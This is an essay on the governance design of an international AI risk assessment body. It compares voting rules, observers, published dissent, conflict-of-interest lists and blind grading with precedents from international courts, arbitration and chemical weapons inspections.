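Few AI experts have no ties to the industry, so strict rules on independence would exclude more of the qualified people than they do in a court. The engineer now deciding technical questions in the Indus dispute faced a similar difficulty when he needed four specialists to model water and silt. He chose all four from ISL, the French company where his own technical assistant is an executive. Pakistan accepted the independence of the first three and later agreed to the fourth, while India did not comment, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Terms of Reference for Modelling Specialists* (2026). A shortage of experts is a reason for an AI risk assessment body to tolerate some ties, but not to let the party it is assessing decide which ones.

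A dangerous model could harm people in many states that have no seat on the body and no AI company. Root thought in 1920 that a state would trust a court more if someone on it understood that state. Giving the developer's government a seat would reassure that government, which is already best placed to examine the model itself, but would probably worry other governments.

### Five assessors and one loyal member

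Suppose five assessors must decide whether a model built by a company in a member state can give an untrained person serious help in attacking a power grid. Suppose that it can, and that a neutral assessor has an 80 per cent chance of recognising this from the evidence. The company's home state may have chosen one of the five, a loyal member who never accepts a finding against the model. The table gives the chance that the body reaches the correct finding if the neutral assessors judge independently.

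| Votes needed for the finding | Five neutral assessors | Four neutral assessors and one loyal member |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 94% | 82% |
| Four of five | 74% | 41% |
| All five | 33% | 0% |

Under a majority vote, the loyal member raises the risk of missing the danger from 6 to 18 per cent. Under unanimity, the body can never reach a finding of danger. If four votes are required, the loyal member cuts the chance of a correct finding almost in half, so that rule is not a safe compromise either.

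Requiring unanimity protects developers from false alarms. If a model were harmless and each of five neutral assessors had a 20 per cent chance of judging it dangerous, they would wrongly condemn it about 6 per cent of the time by majority vote, and about once in three thousand cases by unanimity. Whether that protection justifies missing more dangers depends on the consequences of a finding. A developer can answer a mistaken warning with more tests. If a finding led automatically to a ban, a body might reasonably require more than three votes.

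These invented figures are based on members voting without discussion, but real panels seldom reach consensus that way. Members argue, and honest doubters change their minds, so 33 per cent is probably too low. A member who has decided not to be persuaded is unlikely to change theirs. The other four must then drop the finding or soften it until that member accepts it, perhaps by writing that some tests suggest the model might help an attacker.

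Assessors could avoid much of this if each published an estimate and the body used the median, the middle value. Suppose the four neutral members put the chance that the model could cause serious harm at 30, 35, 40 and 45 per cent, and the loyal member says 5. The median is 35. If a fifth neutral assessor had replaced the loyal member and said 38, the median would have been 38, so the loyal member's estimate lowered it by three points. It would have lowered the average by more than six. Even an answer of zero would not lower the median further, and readers would see one estimate far below the rest.

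A body that judges particular models should therefore decide by majority or median rather than require consensus. The arithmetic behind this is solid, but the recommendation is inferred from it rather than from experience with AI assessors. It also assumes that most members are neutral, since three of the five could set the median if they shared an interest.

### A voting member chosen by the assessed side

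The best argument for giving the assessed state or developer a vote is that it may otherwise refuse to cooperate. The great powers kept their judges in 1920 because the other states wanted them in the court. The governments that host the leading AI companies have at least as much power to refuse, and one of them, the United States, has already voted against the UN Panel.

But a vote may not secure much cooperation. India asked for a neutral engineer in the Indus dispute, and its representatives signed his terms of appointment, but it withdrew in mid-2025 for reasons unconnected with him. It had suspended the treaty after an attack in Kashmir that it blamed on Pakistan, and choosing a member would hardly have changed that. Russia did choose an arbitrator in a case about Ukrainian naval vessels it had detained. When he withdrew because of his health, Russia did not name a successor in time,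 and the President of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea appointed a Vietnamese lawyer to the seat in February 2026, according to the Centre for International Law's *The International Courts & Tribunals Bulletin* (2026).

A developer's appointee could also tell the developer which tests are coming, which would do damage that has no close parallel in court. Assessors often need to keep their tests secret, because a company that knows the questions can train its model to pass them. Slovenia's arbitrator told his government how the judges were leaning, but a leak of the tests could make the results worthless, possibly without anyone noticing.

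A body should reject this rule. The concern about partiality is fairly well supported, given how judges ad hoc vote and that no opposing appointee would balance a partisan assessor. The case is weaker on whether powerful states would let assessors in without getting a vote, because nobody has tested this. If they refused, giving them a seat on a separate council that handled budgets and appointments would do less harm than giving them a seat among the assessors.

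### An observer without a vote

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site in another member state where it suspects a breach. Article IX, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, lets the state that made the demand send an observer, who does not speak for the state under suspicion. The inspected state should normally accept the observer. It can refuse, but the inspectors must then record the refusal in their final report.

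The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets out the detailed procedure. No national of either state may belong to the inspection team. The observer travels to the site, sees what the inspected state allows, and can stay in touch with the home government's embassy throughout. The inspectors must keep the observer informed of their findings and listen to any recommendations, which they can follow or ignore.

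Under managed access, the inspected state can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and ask inspectors to choose a random share of the buildings to enter instead of entering all of them. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has hidden has nothing to do with chemical weapons. It receives a draft of the final report within twenty days of the inspection and can propose changes, but the inspectors' organisation decides whether to adopt them. The report must assess how much access and cooperation the state gave.

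For an AI body, this division of roles seems better than giving the developer a seat. States that might suffer harm could jointly name an observer. The developer could protect its trade secrets, answer questions and comment on a draft. If it withheld something, the assessors would say so in the report, and readers could draw their own conclusions. That would give the developer a reason to disclose information without giving it control over the result.

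Admitting an observer from a rival state risks espionage. The observer might learn how a company trains its models, or pick up details of a dangerous capability while checking that the assessors had tested for it properly. The chemical rules allow constant contact with an embassy, which would be reckless here. An AI body could let the observer attend meetings and follow the procedure, but withhold technical details and forbid outside contact until the report is finished. If the developer's government still refused to admit anyone, the body would record the refusal in its report.

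No one knows how well any of this works in practice. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which would carry out challenge inspections, has received no request for one since the Convention entered into force in 1997, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). States have instead asked it for special missions under other arrangements, in Syria, Britain and elsewhere, perhaps because a formal challenge looks too much like an accusation.

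An AI body should borrow the observer, with those limits, and the developer's right to comment on a draft. The Convention has 193 member states, which is good evidence that governments will formally accept such rules, though it is no evidence that an observer makes an inspection fairer or its findings more believable.

### A neutral expert for technical disputes

The Indus treaty sends technical disagreements to one neutral expert, whose decision is binding. Neither side has its own member, and the two states do not have to agree on whom to appoint. In the current case, the World Bank, which helped negotiate the treaty, appointed Michel Lino after consulting both states, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Indus Waters Treaty Neutral Expert Proceedings (India v. Pakistan)*. Dawn reported that in an earlier dispute over the river Chenab, the Bank appointed a Professor Lafitte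 and announced that both governments had found him suitably qualified.

Lino must decide whether the designs of two Indian plants, Kishenganga and Ratle, comply with the treaty. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Supplementary Rules of Procedure in the Neutral Expert Proceedings* require him to give both states a draft of his decision for comment. His modelling specialists may run simulations but may not evaluate the designs. They work from written instructions that both states can see, and both states will receive the models and all the data. The states can then question the specialists at a recorded meeting.

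This would suit a dispute over a measurement. A developer might claim that assessors got an alarming result only because they gave the model unusual tools or misread its answers. An expert who had no part in the first test could repeat it under written instructions and publish what happened. The developer would get a serious hearing on the point it was best able to contest, and the assessors would still decide how much risk to accept.

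A single expert is a poor choice for the wider question, because no colleague can outvote the expert or write a dissent, and the result depends heavily on who makes the appointment. India and Pakistan could accept the World Bank as the appointing body, but it is hard to name an institution that the United States, China and a hundred smaller countries would all trust to choose one person to judge an AI model.

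The procedure can also be slow. India asked for an expert in October 2016, but the World Bank imposed a pause and did not appoint Lino until October 2022. He now expects to decide in July 2027, nearly eleven years after the request. Meanwhile India has kept building, and the Permanent Court of Arbitration published Lino's warning that India might have to alter finished parts of the Ratle dam. On 31 August 2026 the separate arbitral tribunal barred India from pouring concrete above certain levels until 90 days after Lino's decision. India rejected the ruling, according to Daily Sabah's *Int'l panel rules India to comply with water-sharing with Pakistan*.

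An AI company could release several generations of models in that time. A body that borrowed the neutral expert rule should keep a list of candidates ready, have an outside institution appoint one within days if the developer objects to the first choice, and require the expert to report within weeks. With those changes, the rule is worth adopting for disputes about tests. The evidence for it is moderate. Lino has carried on without India, which shows that one side cannot stop the work by leaving, but nobody yet knows whether India will comply with his decision.

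### Published dissent and the Oxford proposal

In April 2025, before the United Nations had settled the design of its AI panel, three researchers at or connected with Oxford proposed that a committee of 15 to 20 experts write a yearly report and a council of 40 states review it (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*). Any state on the council could publicly record its dissent in a footnote, but it would need the support of two-thirds of the council to change the experts' words.

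Morse and colleagues compare the footnotes to treaty reservations, by which a state accepts a treaty but objects to one of its provisions. A government could have objected to a finding without delaying everyone else. This is a major advantage over the consensus that the IPCC uses to approve its reports, a method they argue is too slow for AI. They also wanted the countries that lead in AI to sit on the council, because leaving them out would damage the panel's credibility. Those countries would therefore have had votes, but no part in writing the report.

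A two-thirds rule still gives governments some power over the science. On a council of 40, any 27 states could rewrite a finding, and any 14 could withhold approval from the whole annual report. The developer's state could do neither alone, so the rule is much safer than a veto. The working groups that supplied the material would also have published their own drafts by then, so readers could see what had changed. This power may be acceptable for a general review of research, because it gets governments to read the review, but it seems too risky for a finding about a named model, because states that depend on the company's products or its government's goodwill might vote to soften the finding.

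The consensus rule for working groups is more awkward. The groups could include up to three experts with ties to industry or civil society, and any of the three could block a decision the others support, like the loyal member among the five assessors. Under the proposal, reports should include all credible positions, which is a partial remedy if the group agrees on which positions are credible.

An assessor's dissent differs from a government's footnote. Hiding it would misrepresent the evidence whenever experts really disagreed, which in this field is often. The best argument against publishing it is that a developer will quote the one dissenter and ignore the other four. In arbitration, dissents by party appointees have overwhelmingly favoured the side that appointed them, and the public might come to expect the same of assessors. But if no party chose any of the assessors, a dissent would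 be more informative than one from a party appointee.

An AI risk assessment body should publish its members' dissents with names and reasons, and let governments and developers add short replies without changing the text. This recommendation draws on the calculation with five assessors and on the ICJ, whose judges have long published separate opinions. It is better supported than most of the rules here, though some scientists might write more cautiously once their names are attached to particular estimates.

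### Nationality limits and the chair

The UN Panel's limit on members per nationality is worth keeping because it broadens representation, giving more regions a member they know. It does much less to prevent conflicts of interest, since several members have foreign employers. A body that also wants independence should limit how many members have main employers from the same home country.

A body can apply a stricter rule when it assesses a particular model. The chemical inspectors exclude nationals of both states concerned. A large panel could likewise keep the developer's compatriots off the small team that judges its model. For an American company's model, that would exclude two of the present UN Panel's forty members. The voting records of national judges support such a rule, though less strongly for AI, because a researcher may dislike a company from her own country as much as a foreigner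 does. Excluded members could still give evidence to the team and comment on its draft.

Excluding everyone who works in the developer's country would go too far. A Senegalese professor at an American university has no obvious stake in how an American company's model scores, and a panel that dropped all such people would lose much of its knowledge.

The ICJ's bar on presiding in a case that involves one's own country is the easiest rule to copy. The member still speaks and votes, but someone else sets the agenda, chooses who drafts, and decides when discussion ends. President Spender's role in the South West Africa case gives some idea of what a chair can do. An AI body should extend the bar to anyone who works for the developer, a competitor, or a major investor in either. There is no good evidence on how many results such a rule would change, but the burden is so small that the rule needs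 little evidence to justify it.

### Disclosure lists and cooling-off periods

The International Bar Association's red, orange and green lists would need new entries for AI. A current job with the developer, or shares in it, belongs on the non-waivable red list. The orange list could include research grants, free computing power, a recent job at the company and money from its leading donors. Published opinions about AI risk in general would be green, as an arbitrator's published opinions on law are now, because excluding people who have published them would exclude much of the field's expertise.

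An AI risk assessment body needs a separate rule for competitors' employees. They may judge a rival's model fairly, but they should not see how it was made. Conflict-of-interest lists written for arbitrators were not designed for this confidentiality risk, which has little to do with bias. The simplest rule is to bar competitors' employees from confidential evidence, which in practice keeps them off the assessment team.

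An AI risk assessment body should adopt arbitration's lists of conflicts of interest. They have worked well enough over two decades that institutions and courts consult them voluntarily. The IPCC's trouble with confidential declarations is a reason to publish members' ties. Apart from the strongly held beliefs that the lists miss, the main objection is that full publication may deter good candidates who value their privacy. The body could therefore publish the type of each tie and a rough range for its value, and disclose exact sums only to an ethics officer.

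Cooling-off periods are a harder case, because they exclude people for jobs they no longer hold. The Oxford proposal would bar current employees of companies and governments, and consultants they pay significant sums, from the expert committee, but it would not bar former employees. An engineer could therefore leave a company on Friday and begin assessing its models on Monday. But a three-year cooling-off period, which might do little harm in law, would leave an AI engineer badly out of date.

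The OPCW generally limits inspectors to seven years, and it reported in 2025 that the limit made it difficult to keep the right mix of skills. In November 2024 its member states had allowed it to rehire former inspectors, and the OPCW says this noticeably improved its work. If a body with trained staff and a fairly stable science struggles to replace its experts, a new AI body should be careful about rules that remove experts.

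An assessment body loses less expertise through restrictions that apply after the work than through those that apply before it, because the assessors have already used what they know. Lino's modelling specialists may not take other projects involving India or Pakistan while they assist him, and may never work on the two plants again. A permanent ban would make little sense for AI assessors, who may have only a handful of possible employers. A reasonable start would be to bar assessors from working for a developer for one year before they assess its models and two years afterwards, and to require them to sell any shares in it. These periods are a judgement, and no study supports them over slightly different ones. The case for some gap on each side is stronger, because without one an assessor could be negotiating a salary with the company while grading its model.

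### Who decides a challenge

If an AI body let colleagues rule on challenges, as ICSID normally does, it would get quick decisions from people who know the work. But members of a standing panel would have to keep working together for years afterwards. In a comparable decision under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Executive Council can vote by a three-quarters majority to stop a challenge inspection as frivolous or abusive, but neither of the states concerned may vote.

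Outsiders, perhaps three retired judges or ethics specialists, should decide challenges to an AI body's panel members, and the body should publish their reasons. People outside the panel would then have more cause to trust the decisions. Arbitration statistics offer only mild support for this arrangement, since outside bodies do not consistently uphold more challenges than a challenged member's colleagues do.

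Developers could still use challenges to delay an assessment even if outside judges decided them, so the work should continue while a challenge is pending, with a substitute following it. If the judges remove an assessor after the report has come out, the body would not have to discard the whole report, whereas ICSID's committee had to annul the whole award in *Eiser*. Each assessor would have published an estimate, so readers could see the median without the removed assessor's figure. In the earlier example, removing the loyal member would raise the median from 35 to 37.5. Recalculating would not undo any influence the person had on colleagues, so a serious case would still call for a new assessment.

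### Hiding the developer instead of the appointer

If the assessed party chooses no assessors, an AI risk assessment body doesn't need blind appointment, in which arbitrators aren't told which party appointed them. If governments insist on choosing some assessors, Puig and Strezhnev's experiment suggests that blind appointment would be better than open appointment, though an assessor chosen by the developer's state might soon guess who appointed them.

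Assessors could also blind the grading of some of their tests. Puig's *Blind Appointments in Arbitration* appeared in a book that also covers biomedical and forensic science, where blinding often means that the person who scores a result does not know whose sample it is. In an AI assessment, one group would run the model, remove the company's name from the answers and mix them with answers from other models. A different group would grade them. A grader who distrusted the company, or who worked for a university it funded, would have less chance to let that affect the grades.

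Graders might recognise a model by its style, and they could not judge its safeguards blind, because they would need to know how its developer deploys it. A body should therefore use blind grading for individual tests and rely on its other rules for the overall judgment. Blind grading of models goes beyond the arbitration research, which did not examine whether people treat a familiar company's model more leniently. A panel could easily test this by showing some graders the companies' names and comparing their scores with those of the other graders.
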